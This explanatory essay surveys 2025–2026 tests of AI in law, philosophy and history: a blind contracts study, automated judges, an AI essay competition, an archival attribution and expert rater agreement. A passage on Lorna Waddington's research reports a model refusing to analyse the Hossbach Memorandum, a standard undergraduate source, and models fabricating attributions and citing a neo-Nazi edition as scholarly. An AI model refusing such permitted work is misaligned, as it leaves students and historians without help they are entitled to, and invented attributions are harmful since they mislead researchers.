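The judges' instructions mentioned clarity, legal accuracy and usefulness for teaching but required one overall choice, so the votes don't measure how often the AI answers were correct. In one question, a buyer backs out of a contract to pay $35,000 for an imported sports car. The dealer pays an auction site $500 to list the car and sells it there for $30,000, and the new owner immediately resells it for $40,000. If the auction was commercially reasonable, the dealer can recover the $5,000 shortfall plus the $500 fee. A judge might reasonably prefer an answer that explained the principle well but left out the fee over one that gave $5,500 with no explanation.

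Harm flags come closer to measuring correctness, because a badly wrong answer would presumably harm a student. But a judge could also flag an answer for being confusing or too brief, and might overlook an error. In a trial run, each choice averaged about 45 seconds, which is enough time for a contracts professor to notice a misstated rule but not to look up a case. The flags are still good evidence that the AI answers had fewer obvious faults.

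Salinas and colleagues chose law partly because two opposing answers to a legal question can both be good. Co-author Sarath Sanga of Yale says in Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026) that the team wanted to know whether AI could meet the unwritten standard by which lawyers assess one another's arguments, and he concludes that it could. However, the professors who wrote the 40 questions labelled 24 of them as having a clear answer, including eight of the ten hypotheticals. They labelled only ten as having no clear answer, because the legal standard was vague or the authorities conflicted or were silent.

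One of those ten questions concerns an aunt who promises to replace her nephew's wages if he gives up his part-time job to study. Courts usually won't enforce a promise unless something is given in exchange for it, called "consideration", and the professors had to say whether his quitting counts. She may be buying his extra study time or making a gift that he can use only if he quits. The AI systems did about as well on these unclear questions as on clear ones, which is encouraging, but ten questions are too few to show much about how AI handles contested law.

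Salinas and colleagues also argue that the judges applied a common standard, because they agreed with one another more often than their shared preference for AI answers required. When several judges saw the same pair of answers, one by Gemini and one by a professor, two judges agreed about 77 per cent of the time on policy questions, 68 per cent on cases and statutes, and 65 per cent on doctrine and hypotheticals. The researchers compare these figures with the minimum that this preference would require, |1 − 2p|, where p is the share of judges who chose the AI answer. If p is 0.75, the minimum is 50 per cent.

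That test is too easy to pass, since agreement calculated in this way can never fall below the minimum. Judges who each picked the AI answer three times in four, with no other standard in common, would agree 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Agreement is well above that level on policy questions but barely above it on doctrine and hypotheticals. A second analysis by Salinas and colleagues, based on correlations, also supports a shared standard. Even so, professors who all favoured AI overall seem to have disagreed a good deal about which AI answers were better than a colleague's.

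### Whether fluent prose won the votes

Language models write fluently, and a tired reader may mistake fluency for quality. To test this, Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of each answer, including length, readability, confidence of tone and number of legal references, and tried to predict the votes from these features alone. Being one standard deviation longer than its rival, on a logarithmic scale, nearly doubled an answer's odds of winning. Easier vocabulary and shorter sentences slightly lowered the odds, as did asking the student questions.

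The length limits had not removed this advantage entirely. They were based on the sample answers that professors submitted with their questions, not on the answers that the judges later compared. But the AI answers won more often than the seven features together predicted, and the researchers conclude that the content of these answers probably explains at least part of their advantage.

This is fairly good evidence against the suspicion that the AI systems won by writing more. It is weaker evidence against the objection that they won by writing more fluently, because formulas based on word counts and sentence length can't detect whether one sentence leads naturally to the next. The unexplained part of the advantage could come from better legal content, better prose or both. An editor could help separate the two effects by rewriting the professors' answers in Gemini's style without changing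 the legal content. If the professors then won half the votes, style would have been the main reason they lost originally.

The professors had good reason to reward clear writing from a tutor, though, because students don't learn much from a correct explanation they can't follow. Rewarding good prose would be more worrying in a test of research, where it can hide a weak argument.

### Three minutes per answer

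The professors had little chance to do their best work. They were asked to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to avoid research and long reflection. At 40 words a minute, typing 90 words takes more than two minutes, which leaves less than one for thinking. The AI systems had a word limit but no comparable limit on how much they could reason before answering.

Salinas and colleagues reply that these conditions are realistic, since professors answer students' questions quickly and from memory. They add that they used the AI systems with default settings and didn't tune them for the task, so the systems might have done better too. They also repeated the analysis without the 14 answers, out of 153, for which a professor had done research or didn't teach the subject, and the results hardly changed. This shows that unfamiliar topics didn't cause the professors' poor results,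 but it doesn't show how well the professors would have done with an hour to write and access to a library.

Two facts suggest that haste wasn't the whole explanation. The professors were told that colleagues would compare their answers blindly with those of language models, which gave them a reason to try. The professor who matched the AI systems also had the same time limit as the one who won 3 per cent of comparisons. A student with a routine question about contracts would probably get a better short answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro than from most of these professors at the end of a class, but the study doesn't show that Gemini had more knowledge of contract law than they did.

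### Newer models and longer work

Salinas and colleagues extended the comparison to newer models, using Meta's Llama-4 Maverick as an automated judge for another 42,652 pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, and every AI system beat the professors on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the researchers suspect that Google had stopped tuning its models specifically for teaching.

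Before relying on Maverick, the researchers checked that it agreed with the majority of professors as often as the most typical professor did. This check is useful but limited, because a judge that always chose the AI answer would also have agreed with the majority on most of the pairs that included a professor's answer. The professors also never saw the newer models' answers. Automated judges can also be superficial. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that the one that overrated the Polish procurement judgments commented more on surface features than on legal substance. Maverick's results make it likely that newer models still beat three-minute answers, but they are weak evidence for the researchers' claim that the gap has widened.

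These results concern short answers to first-year questions, most of which the professors must have explained many times. A 90-word answer can state a rule and apply it to some facts, but it has no room to reconcile two lines of cases or answer a serious objection, and nobody expected it to contain an original idea. Salinas and colleagues limit their conclusion to short answers of this kind and do not claim that the AI systems could sustain a longer tutoring session or write a law review article.

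They also acknowledge that many earlier studies found leading models unfit for legal analysis or for advising students. They attribute the difference partly to the tasks and partly to the scoring, since those studies mostly measured accuracy instead of preference. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) shows how much the task can matter. It tested an AI model on the "write-on" exams that five student-edited law reviews use to choose some of their staff. The model did not reach the standard for admission at any of them, and wherever scores were available, it scored well below the average successful student. The model is now old, and the exams call for different skills from explaining contract law to a beginner, so the result is compatible with Gemini's success.

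A blind comparison closer to scholarship could use one of the ten questions without a clear answer. A contracts specialist would have several days and a library to write an essay on it, and a current model would have the same sources. Someone would check both sets of citations before other specialists read the two essays and voted. Each vote would take hours instead of 45 seconds, but it would be much better evidence of whether the model can do a legal scholar's work.

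## Whole essays, articles and archival discoveries

Someone has to give a model a whole project and read the result to learn whether it can sustain an argument for twenty pages or find a document that nobody has connected with a question. Philosophers, historians and lawyers tried this in 2026. Most of the evidence so far comes from case reports, in which one scholar describes one project. These reports can be convincing about a single project but may give little idea of how the next one would go.

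### The AI Philosophy Competition

Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell are running a competition for philosophy essays written mostly by AI. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. The rules allowed some human guidance, and entrants had to submit a methodology report explaining how they produced each essay. The top three essays will win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and the judges can divide another $5,000 among entrants with creative methods. The judges include David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, and the ethicist Hilary Greaves.

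AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could also enter if a named person acted as "human custodian" and handled the correspondence. An agent calling itself Clips produced an essay of about 2,300 words and emailed Weinberg, who edits the philosophy news site Daily Nous, about its trouble with this rule (Weinberg 2026, *A Request from an AI*). It was the first request he had received from an AI agent.

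If the judges admire the winning essay, that will be good evidence that a model with a little help can write philosophy worth reading. Producing something that merely looks like philosophy is no longer much of a test. Seth Lazar of Johns Hopkins University says that AI systems can now "one-shot a superficially-plausible philosophy paper", writing it from a single prompt (quoted in Weinberg 2026, *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*). Specialists are the most likely to notice if an essay is only superficially plausible.

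The methodology reports may be as informative as the essays. If only one in a hundred of a model's drafts is good, an entrant who generates 300 has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one good draft (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), but recognising it takes much of a philosopher's skill. Judges can't tell from the essay alone whether the model wrote it at the first attempt or a philosopher chose it from many drafts. The entrant can make this clear to readers by reporting how many drafts there were and who chose between them.

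The competition has no human essays for comparison, so first prize will go to the best AI essay even if a good graduate student could easily have written a better one. The judges could partly make up for this by saying whether they would recommend the winner to a journal. They also know that AI wrote most of every entry, which may make them judge more harshly, as lawyers did when they rated a document labelled as AI-written.

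*Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that the Marc Sanders Foundation will offer, alongside its usual prize, a one-off prize for essays in the philosophy of mind that allows but doesn't require AI use. Entrants for the one-off prize must remove anything that would reveal whether they used a model, or which one. If some of them write without AI, the judges will compare both kinds of essay without knowing which is which. But authors decide for themselves whether their paper counts as AI-assisted, so a model might have polished a few sentences in one "assisted" essay and supplied the main argument of another.

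In Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition*, the philosopher Brian Leiter calls the competition's judges good but raises a different worry, that the panel leans towards fairly technical areas of philosophy, where one might expect language models to do better. He says the judges may find the essays poor, or they may find that AI-assisted work is as good as the real thing in a field such as formal epistemology, which uses logic and probability to study belief and evidence, in which case, he jokes, universities can stop hiring formal epistemologists.

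Leiter is probably right that the choice of judges matters. Two of the judges, Branden Fitelson and Kenny Easwaran, work on probability and belief, so entrants who looked up the panel had a reason to submit essays on those topics. On the LALA benchmark, the leading models were also stronger in logic than in literary analysis. But a technical panel is well placed to catch a mistake in a technical essay, so a win there would be hard to achieve. It would be little evidence that a model can interpret Hegel, though. If the organisers publish the judges' opinions by topic, readers can see how far any success extends beyond the technical fields.

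### An anonymous sketchbook from 1808

Mark Humphries, who studies the fur trade at Wilfrid Laurier University in Ontario, had been trying since 2022 to identify the artist behind an anonymous 1808 sketchbook owned by Yale's Beinecke Library. In November 2026 he gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which returned a possible name in 22 minutes.

*GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) describes the sketchbook, which opens in March 1808 with the coast of Newfoundland, seen from a passing ship. Next come scenes of Lower Canada (now Quebec), including Sir John Johnson's house and the fortifications at Chambly. The artist reached Chaudière Falls, at what is now Ottawa, on 8 June, and later drew Fort St. Joseph on Lake Huron. The captions are short, but the handwriting is distinctive, with capitals that run forward under the line and long-tailed d's that curl back around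 the whole word.

This isn't much to go on. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) notes that only three captions have dates and that thousands of people travelled the same route in the early nineteenth century. Astra's candidate was Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot, Viscount of Chabot, a French aristocrat who had served in the British Army. The case for him runs as follows:

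1. Joseph Frobisher, a fur trader in Montreal, wrote in his diary on 6 June 1808 that Chabot had left for the interior with William McGillivray and William McKay. The artist was at Chaudière Falls two days later.
2. A footnote in a 2014 doctoral thesis by the historian Juliette Reboul mentions a diary of Chabot's journey.
3. The diary survives on microfilm in the Lafayette Collection, and Cleveland State University has copies.
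4. Humphries ordered reproductions and found that the handwriting resembled the captions and that the dates and places matched.
5. On 18 June, Chabot recorded arriving at Fort St. Joseph and wrote, "I made a sketch." He described the same view of the fort that appears in the sketchbook.

The identification depends mainly on the fifth step. McGillivray and McKay were on the same journey, so the dates and places alone would fit at least three men. The handwriting helps to separate them, but Geekweek Interia's *Tajemnica sprzed 200 lat rozwiązana w 22 minuty. AI zidentyfikowała autora szkicownika* (2026) reports that Humphries thought the two hands looked identical but does not consider himself an expert on handwriting. The diarist's statement that he drew this fort, from this angle, in the right month is much harder to explain away.

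Humphries chose the problem, Astra traced the evidence as far as the microfilm, and Humphries did the rest. Checking the sources and turning the finding into a piece of scholarship took him about three working days, according to Yeni Akit's *200 yıllık tarihi gizem 20 dakikada çözüldü* (2026). He still presents the case as a sign that frontier models can increasingly do historical research "end to end". That is a little generous, since the decisive evidence came from a diary that Astra had located but not read. But Astra may not have had access to the diary, and a professor who sent a research assistant to read it would still get credit for identifying the right archive.

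Humphries also gave the problem to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It correctly named Chabot after about 35 minutes but missed the diary, so a historian with only its answer would have had a plausible name without proof.

### Who has checked the attribution

The best check came from two people who had already identified Chabot. Abe Zettek, the curator at Fort William Historical Park in Ontario, contacted Humphries after he published his post. Humphries (2026), in *The Implications of Fast History*, reports that Zettek and a colleague, Shawn Patterson, had made the identification two years earlier while preparing a museum exhibit, and that Zettek later found the diary too. They had put none of this online, so Astra could hardly have copied their answer. Humphries had unknowingly helped start their search by sending Parks Canada a copy of the fort picture in January 2023. The two identifications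 were therefore made separately, although both investigations began with the same picture.

A Yale librarian welcomed the finding, but the university has not acted on it, according to 凤凰网's *破解200年谜团！历史学家：AI存在局限性，对它很矛盾* (2026), which summarises an interview Humphries gave to *Business Insider*. A specialist in early nineteenth-century handwriting could usefully compare the diary with the captions before anyone changes the catalogue.

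Zettek and Patterson's success also changes the press's account. Hardly anyone had been in a position to try to solve the mystery, which Radar Digital says had gone unsolved for more than two centuries. Yale bought the sketchbook from a private collector less than two years before December 2022, when it was still not online. Zettek and Patterson found the answer within a few years while working on an exhibit. The model was far faster than they were, but it did not solve a problem that generations of historians had tried and failed to solve.

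Some historians objected that the case isn't representative of their work. Humphries takes this seriously, because an outlier would be of little use in predicting the profession's future. He replies that Zettek, a professional public historian, had worked on the same problem and followed a very similar process. He also draws a comparison with mathematics, where AI's first solutions to Erdős problems (puzzles left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős) led many mathematicians to say that professionals didn't study that kind of problem, but harder results followed. Humphries accepts that the same isn't guaranteed to happen in the humanities.

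Zettek's work shows that historians take on such problems, and curators probably do so often, but not that the problem is typical of the discipline. Humphries looked for one that was "obscure but bounded", with an answer that a document could confirm. Now that historians have the diary, which runs to about 162 pages, they can ask what it adds to the history of the fur trade and how far to trust an aristocratic visitor's view of it, questions they can't settle from microfilm. Other historians have said that a person could have done the same work, and Humphries agrees, but he doubts that anyone would want to spend years checking the hundreds of names in the sources.

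Despite these reservations, the sketchbook provides evidence that none of the benchmarks can, because only an attempt at a whole project shows whether a model can put the steps of research together. Many HistBench questions supply the relevant document, but with the sketchbook the model had to decide where to look, rule out the wrong travellers and see why a footnote in a thesis mattered.

### Alchemy, ciphers and a Nazi children's book

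Benjamin Breen tried several smaller problems in September 2026. In one, GPT-6 Astra identified the passage in a French alchemical text that Isaac Newton had freely translated into Latin. Breen writes only that the identification "seems" to be new. His caution is appropriate because it is hard to establish that no Newton scholar has noticed the match before, even though anyone who reads both languages can check it by comparing the passages.

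Breen also asked Astra about *Liber Loagaeth*, a book of apparent code that the Elizabethan scholar John Dee believed to be in the language of angels. Dee's assistant, Edward Kelley, had claimed to receive it by revelation. Astra concluded that the book consisted almost entirely of nonsense syllables rather than code. It also compared patterns of repetition in the text with Dee's diary and found that Kelley began to repeat himself more after a certain date, as if he were getting lazy.

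Breen finds this convincing, partly because Kelley was "pretty clearly a charlatan", but that was already a reason to expect nonsense before the model did any work. Failing to find a code is also weaker evidence than deciphering one, because the code may be too hard. A fairer test would mix Dee's text with invented gibberish and real messages in difficult ciphers, and see whether the model could sort them.

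Ciphers seem to offer firmer results. In *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, Jaff (2026) reports that the model appears to have solved a 370-year-old puzzle by Sir Thomas Urquhart within a day. The puzzle is two lines of 32 numbers each. With so few numbers, the solution's credibility depends largely on how simple the decoding rule is. A single short rule that turns all 64 numbers into sensible English is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but almost any sentence will fit if the solver may change the rule from one number to the next.

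A decipherment can be right even when nobody knows how the model reached it. Breen describes how Astra broke a German army Enigma message of 10 July 1941 that had resisted earlier attempts. The researcher Frode Weierud had announced on his website that the German federal archives held collections of related radio messages, some of them in plain text. With a plain copy of a message, a codebreaker knows what words to look for in the enciphered one. Astra apparently found Weierud's note, and it cited archive files that are not on his site. Weierud can't tell whether it got into the archive's digitised collections or found the files elsewhere. This matters little to a codebreaker, since the message can now be read, but a historian who wanted to cite those files would need to know where they came from.

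*The Presence of Absence* (Waddington, 2026) reports more trouble with a simpler task. Lorna Waddington, a historian at the University of Leeds, asked ChatGPT for the exact publication date of *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book published in Germany in 1938. The date matters because the book's meaning depends partly on whether it came before or after events such as the November pogrom. ChatGPT replied that the book was written by Julius Streicher, who was actually its publisher; the author was Ernst Hiemer. In the same session, it pointed out a reference to the book in Joseph Goebbels's diary, which Waddington confirmed was real. In a later session, it denied that Goebbels had ever mentioned the book. In a third, it linked to a neo-Nazi edition that it described as a scholarly resource.

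Waddington reports other failures by models from several companies. Gemini attributed a passage of *Mein Kampf* to the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart, dated it to 1932 and gave a plausible context for the false attribution. Another system described caricatures of Jewish politicians on an election poster as idealised "Aryans". One refused to analyse the Hossbach Memorandum, a record of a 1937 meeting about Hitler's war plans that undergraduates have studied for decades. Such a refusal can end a project on the Third Reich, however capable the model is.

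Waddington concludes that only people who already know the material can see these errors, and they are the people who least need the tool. That is true of omissions. In June 2025, four leading models explained forest management without mentioning Indigenous methods, and a reader who had never heard of those methods would not have noticed the omission. But the claim is too strong for errors about a named source. A student can find the author of *Der Giftpilz* on its title page, and Humphries could test Astra's theory about Chabot because it came with a diary to read. Waddington, who has used AI for research for two and a half years, also credits AI with leading to Japanese foreign ministry records that were new to a specialist.

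### The attempts that nobody counts

Neither Humphries nor Waddington reports the total number of attempts, so Humphries's success and Waddington's failures don't show how often AI systems succeed at this work. Waddington doesn't say how many sessions went well, and gives no model version for the *Giftpilz* answers, so they may come from a system much weaker than Astra. Scholars are also more likely to write about a striking success or an absurd mistake than about a chatbot that was moderately useful.

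A single success is weak evidence of reliability, even when it is honestly reported. Humphries says he hoped the result would be informative whichever way it came out, so he might have published a failure too. Even if he would have, one success in one attempt is compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere between 2.5 and 100 per cent. The three sessions about *Der Giftpilz* contradicted one another, which shows how much can change from one attempt to the next.

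Case reports also lack controls. Nobody gave a second historian the sketchbook, a search engine and a fixed number of hours for comparison. The grading is usually not blind either, because the person who judges the result chose the problem, ran the model and knows where the answer came from.

Historians could fix much of this while still using real research problems. Curators like Zettek sometimes know things they haven't published. Twenty of them could each contribute one solved but unpublished problem. Several models and several historians could attempt all twenty, and the curators could mark the reports without knowing who had written them. The answers would have to stay secret until the end. New Savanna (2025) reprints an essay by Elon Danziger, who tried ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on the mystery of the origins of Florence's baptistery. Danziger had solved it and published the solution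 the year before, so a chatbot could have given the right answer by repeating it.

### AI-written law articles

Lawyers have used AI to produce a complete article, but there is little evidence so far of how good it is. TaxProf Blog's *Perlman: Generative AI and the Future of Legal Scholarship* presents an article by Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University's law school, "but mostly Claude Fable 5". The model took less than an hour. Perlman asked it for a groundbreaking theory about the future of legal scholarship in a world with AI, one that would appeal to the most selective law reviews. He also asked for dense footnotes and carefully checked citations in the standard American format.

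The prompt let the model choose the thesis, so this is a fairly clean test of whether a model can produce an entire article. It doesn't establish that the theory is groundbreaking, even though the prompt called for originality. TaxProf Blog offers no assessment beyond asking whether the article is worth reading. The contracts professors, by contrast, voted blind on the short answers they compared. To judge Perlman's article properly, specialists would have to check every footnote and decide whether earlier scholars had proposed the theory.

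The topic also makes the task easier, because an article about the future of scholarship can be mostly speculation and doesn't have to get case law right, as one about a conflict between two lines of cases would.

Meanwhile, AI-written text has reached the leading law reviews. Julian Nyarko, who led the contracts study, ran their articles through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. Leiter Reports' *How often is AI being used to write (some or all of)* gives the results:

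| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles examined | 273 | 165 |
| Articles with any sign of AI text | 9 (3.3%) | 25 (15.2%) |
| Articles with more than 5% AI text | 5 (1.8%) | 9 (5.5%) |
| AI share of all words | 0.20% | 1.10% |

False alarms are unlikely to explain the rise. Even if every article Pangram flagged in 2025 was a false alarm, the same error rate would account for only five or six of the 25 flagged in 2026. Most of the AI use was light, and four of the 25 articles showed signs of AI only in the abstract or summary. But Pangram attributed 64.6 per cent of the words in one article to AI, and Leiter thinks its author should lose their job.

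These figures measure AI use and are poor evidence of quality. One author may have worked out an original argument and asked a model only to tidy the prose, which would leave a lot of AI text in the article. Another may have taken the argument from a model and rewritten it by hand, which would leave no trace. Students edit most American law reviews, so an article may be accepted without a specialist's approval.

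The count also leaves out rejected submissions, so it can't show whether articles with AI text are accepted more or less often than others. Suppose law reviews receive 1,000 articles and accept 20, of which three, or 15 per cent, contain AI text. If 50 of the 1,000 submissions contained AI text, the reviews accepted 6 per cent of those and 1.8 per cent of the rest, which would suggest that AI helps. If 400 did, the reviews accepted 0.75 per cent of those and 2.8 per cent of the rest, which would suggest the opposite.

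Philosophers have argued about how strongly publication indicates an article's quality. Eric Schwitzgebel, who ran the experiment with Dennett's answers, thinks readers with little time can take an article more seriously if it appeared in *Ethics*, because several experts judged it worthy, and that knowing a human expert wrote it gives them a further reason. In the comments on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, Dale E. Miller replies that acceptance by *Ethics* is such strong evidence of an article's worth that it then hardly matters whether the author is human. Another commenter, a logician, says papers vary dramatically in quality even in top journals.

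Miller's point holds only if the refereeing is sound. One commenter noted that the cultural studies journal *Social Text* published an article in 1996 that the physicist Alan Sokal had deliberately filled with nonsense. Another replied that no physicist had reviewed it. Philosophy journals now have a similar weakness. In *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, Weinberg (2026) notes that AI-written articles have appeared in peer-reviewed journals, some referees' reports are also AI-written, and AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals. Editors who want an acceptance to count as evidence of what AI can do would need to report how many AI-generated submissions they received and make sure that people refereed them.

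## How far experts agree with one another

A journal's acceptance of an article is good evidence of its quality only if other competent referees would probably have accepted it too. The same goes for every test that relies on experts' judgement. If two experts give the same essay different marks, no model can match both. How a tester should handle this depends on why the experts differ.

### Why experts disagree

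Philosophers' best-known disagreements are over conclusions. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey completed by 1,785 philosophers, about 23 per cent of those invited. On Newcomb's problem, 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes, 31 per cent favoured taking one, and 30 per cent gave some other answer. If a closed-answer question counted only "two boxes" as correct, about six in ten philosophers would be marked wrong. Waiting for them to agree won't help much, because support for most positions shifted by less than two percentage points among people who answered the survey in both 2009 and 2020. Most philosophers don't regard such disagreement as a sign that someone has made a mistake, since 70 per cent think two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree.

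Experts can also disagree about what makes work good. For her book *How Professors Think* (2009), the sociologist Michèle Lamont interviewed members of panels that award grants and fellowships in the humanities and social sciences. Historians largely agreed on what good scholarship looks like, but literary scholars were divided, and some doubted that quality exists apart from readers' judgements of it. Panellists also tended to defer to whoever knew the applicant's field best, so a unanimous decision may reflect only one independent opinion.

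Bourget and Chalmers found similar divisions over method. Half of philosophers counted appeals to intuition among the most useful methods, and 29 per cent rejected them. For the history of philosophy, 61 per cent favoured reconstructing a past thinker's arguments in modern terms and 44 per cent favoured reading them in their historical context (some chose both). Two careful referees, one from each camp, could mark the same essay on Descartes very differently.

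Scholars sometimes disagree about what a text means, even after centuries of study. Kant distinguished things as they appear to us from things in themselves. In the survey, 45 per cent thought he was describing one world in two ways, and 35 per cent thought he meant two worlds. Similarly, 53 per cent said Plato believed we can know only the forms, the perfect and unchanging originals of things like beauty and justice, while 28 per cent said he believed we can know ordinary objects as well.

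Carelessness also causes some disagreement. A rater skims a paragraph, misses a "not", or guesses what share of an essay's claims are true without going through them. To find out how much disagreement is careless, and how much of the rest persists after discussion, people have to rate the same work separately and then discuss where they differ.

### Fifty-two objections and eight hours of argument

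Cooper and colleagues tested how far raters agree on part of LMCA, their dataset of rated objections to philosophical texts. They randomly chose 52 objections to 19 texts. Four people rated all of them, a fifth rated the first 43 and a sixth the first 23, all without seeing one another's ratings. Emery Cooper, the main rater, didn't know which objections belonged to the test, though the others usually did. The raters then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They were to change a rating only because of a point about the objection itself, not merely because others disagreed.

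The table gives each rater's average distance from the group's average final rating, on the dataset's weighted measure of error, where 0 would be a perfect match:

| Ratings | All 52 objections | The 23 that all six people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Experts before discussion, best to worst | 0.081–0.127 | 0.064–0.149 |
| Experts after discussion, best to worst | 0.058–0.069 | 0.044–0.065 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

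On the whole set, GPT-5 did worse than every expert did on their first attempt. On the smaller set, it was about as accurate as the least accurate expert, though the margins of error there are wide.

This comparison slightly favours the human experts, because each expert's own final rating is part of the average. With four raters, someone who never changed a rating would appear a quarter closer to the group than they were to the other three. Cooper and colleagues also made a comparison without this flaw, using the 209 objections in the whole dataset that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld had rated. Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, and GPT-5's by 0.208. Two other raters had errors of 0.159 and 0.151 on smaller sets, against 0.204 and 0.211 for GPT-5. So the experts agreed with one another better than the best model of September 2025 agreed with them. But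 a model would not need to improve much to match them, and Cooper and colleagues said at the time that top models were getting close to expert performance.

Much of the initial disagreement came from carelessness. Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before seeing anyone else's, which cut her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult models' ratings while rechecking, but thought they helped much less than looking again. Large gaps in correctness scores often arose because a rater had estimated by eye, and misjudged, how many of an objection's claims were true. The raters usually settled these gaps quickly.

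Most of the other large gaps between ratings came from different interpretations of a text or an objection, or from different views of how much detail an objection needs before it refutes anything. For example, the raters disagreed about the main conclusion of a blog post by Oesterheld, who was one of the raters. They also disagreed about how much credit to give when a language model made a correct point, apparently by accident, and then showed in the next sentence that it hadn't understood it. Occasionally, two raters gave an objection's strength as, say, 0.4 and 0.6, and found no concrete reason for the difference when they discussed it.

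After the meetings, nearly all the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less between any two raters, but three had not. In one of the three, the raters still found each other's interpretations implausible.

Another case concerned a text arguing that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, only their ability to use it, because only other people's actions can make someone unfree. An objection to this compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removes their legs just after birth. Both live under the same constraint, so it seems odd to call one free to walk and the other unfree. Three raters gave the objection overall scores between 0.70 and 0.78, while Cooper gave it 0.35. The objection works only on readers who share this intuition, and more discussion can't give it to those who don't.

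The last was about a proposal to make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The objection was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Overall scores were 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. Anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it restricts choice, so one rater may feel that the objection adds nothing, while another may feel that it is worth making because the text never mentions so obvious a problem. Historians reviewing a book disagree in much the same way about whether the author overlooked a problem or thought it too familiar to mention.

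### What a perfect judge would score

When experts' ratings contain errors, even a flawless judge will fail to match them. The usual way to estimate by how much is to assume that every rating is the work's true quality plus a random error, and that different raters' errors are equally large on average and have nothing to do with one another. Two raters then agree only because they are responding to the same quality. If V is the variance (the spread) of true quality and E is the variance of a rater's errors, the correlation between two raters is:

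r = V / (V + E)

A perfect judge makes no errors, so that judge's correlation with a single rater is:

V / √[V × (V + E)] = √r

If two raters correlate at 0.72, a perfect judge would correlate with either of them at √0.72, or about 0.85. The 0.72 is illustrative, but it gives the same ceiling of about 85 that Cooper's team estimates for LMCA. A model that agrees with experts as well as they agree with one another therefore matches a typical expert and still has room to improve.

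This depends on the errors being independent. Suppose 50 per cent of the variation in ratings comes from true quality, 22 per cent from the raters' shared preference for long essays, and 28 per cent from random error. The raters still correlate at 0.72, because they agree about length as well as quality. But a perfect judge, who ignores length, correlates with them at only √0.50, or 0.71, while a judge who shares their preference correlates at 0.85. The test would rank the worse judge higher, and the raters' agreement would not reveal the mistake.

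The formula fails in a different way when critics belong to rival schools. Suppose that half of a large group of critics care most about form and half about historical context. Members of a school agree perfectly, and the two schools' ratings correlate at 0.44. Half of all pairs of critics then correlate at 1 and half at 0.44, which again averages 0.72. A model that adopts one school's standards will correlate at 1 with that school and 0.44 with the other. A model that averages the two schools' ratings will correlate at 0.85 with both, but no critic holds that compromise view. The disagreement between the schools isn't error unless one of them is wrong.

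Random error affects comparisons between models much less than it affects individual marks, because it tends to cancel out over many questions. On the LALA benchmark, Foster and colleagues compared human grades with those of an automated judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sets of grades ranked the 17 models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.988. Grades for each model on each question correlated at only 0.619, and about a fifth of them differed by at least one point on a scale from 0 to 2. Some of that disagreement must come from differences in the answers, since Sol graded responses to reworded versions of the questions. Adding more questions would not cancel out a preference that all the graders share.

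### Economists, referees and GPT-5 Pro

Few published studies seem to measure how well referees in the humanities agree. The doctoral students who took KRISTEVA, a close-reading test, agreed only moderately, even though choosing among four options is much easier than judging an article.

The nearest parallel for whole pieces of research comes from the social sciences. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers, mostly in economics, and publishes the results. The evaluators rate each paper from 0 to 100 on seven criteria, relative to other serious recent research in the area. Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask the Model*, gave GPT-5 Pro the same papers and criteria in a single prompt, and compared its ratings with the experts' on 45 papers. These are the rank correlations:

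| Criterion | One expert with another | GPT-5 Pro with the experts' average |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Logic and communication | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Relevance to global priorities | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Open science | −0.03 | 0.13 |

The two columns are not quite comparable. The model was compared with the average of two experts, which contains less random error than a single expert's judgments and is therefore easier to match. Klotzbücher and colleagues correct for this and put GPT-5 Pro's overall correlation at 0.44, almost the same as the experts' 0.43. With so few papers, the experts' figure could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.66.

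The researchers conclude that the model is comparable to an additional expert, which is true of the order in which it ranked the papers. But on Pearson correlation, which also reflects the distances between ratings, two experts reached 0.57 and GPT-5 Pro only 0.34, even though the model had the easier target. One likely reason is that the model gave ratings closer to the middle of the scale to papers that the experts thought excellent or very poor. This would matter to a funder choosing the best three papers out of fifty.

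Klotzbücher and colleagues also set the ceiling for models too low by treating the experts' agreement with one another as the most any model could realistically reach. Under the standard model of random error, a perfect judge would correlate with one evaluator at √0.43, or about 0.66. GPT-5 Pro and the typical evaluator both fall well short of that.

Two paid specialists reading the same paper hardly agreed on how far it advanced knowledge. This is the finding that matters most for the humanities, because the criterion is close to the originality and significance that the UK's research assessors look for. The specialists agreed more about evidence and methods, where there is more to check. If historians and critics are similar, a model's marks for originality will depend heavily on who reads its work.

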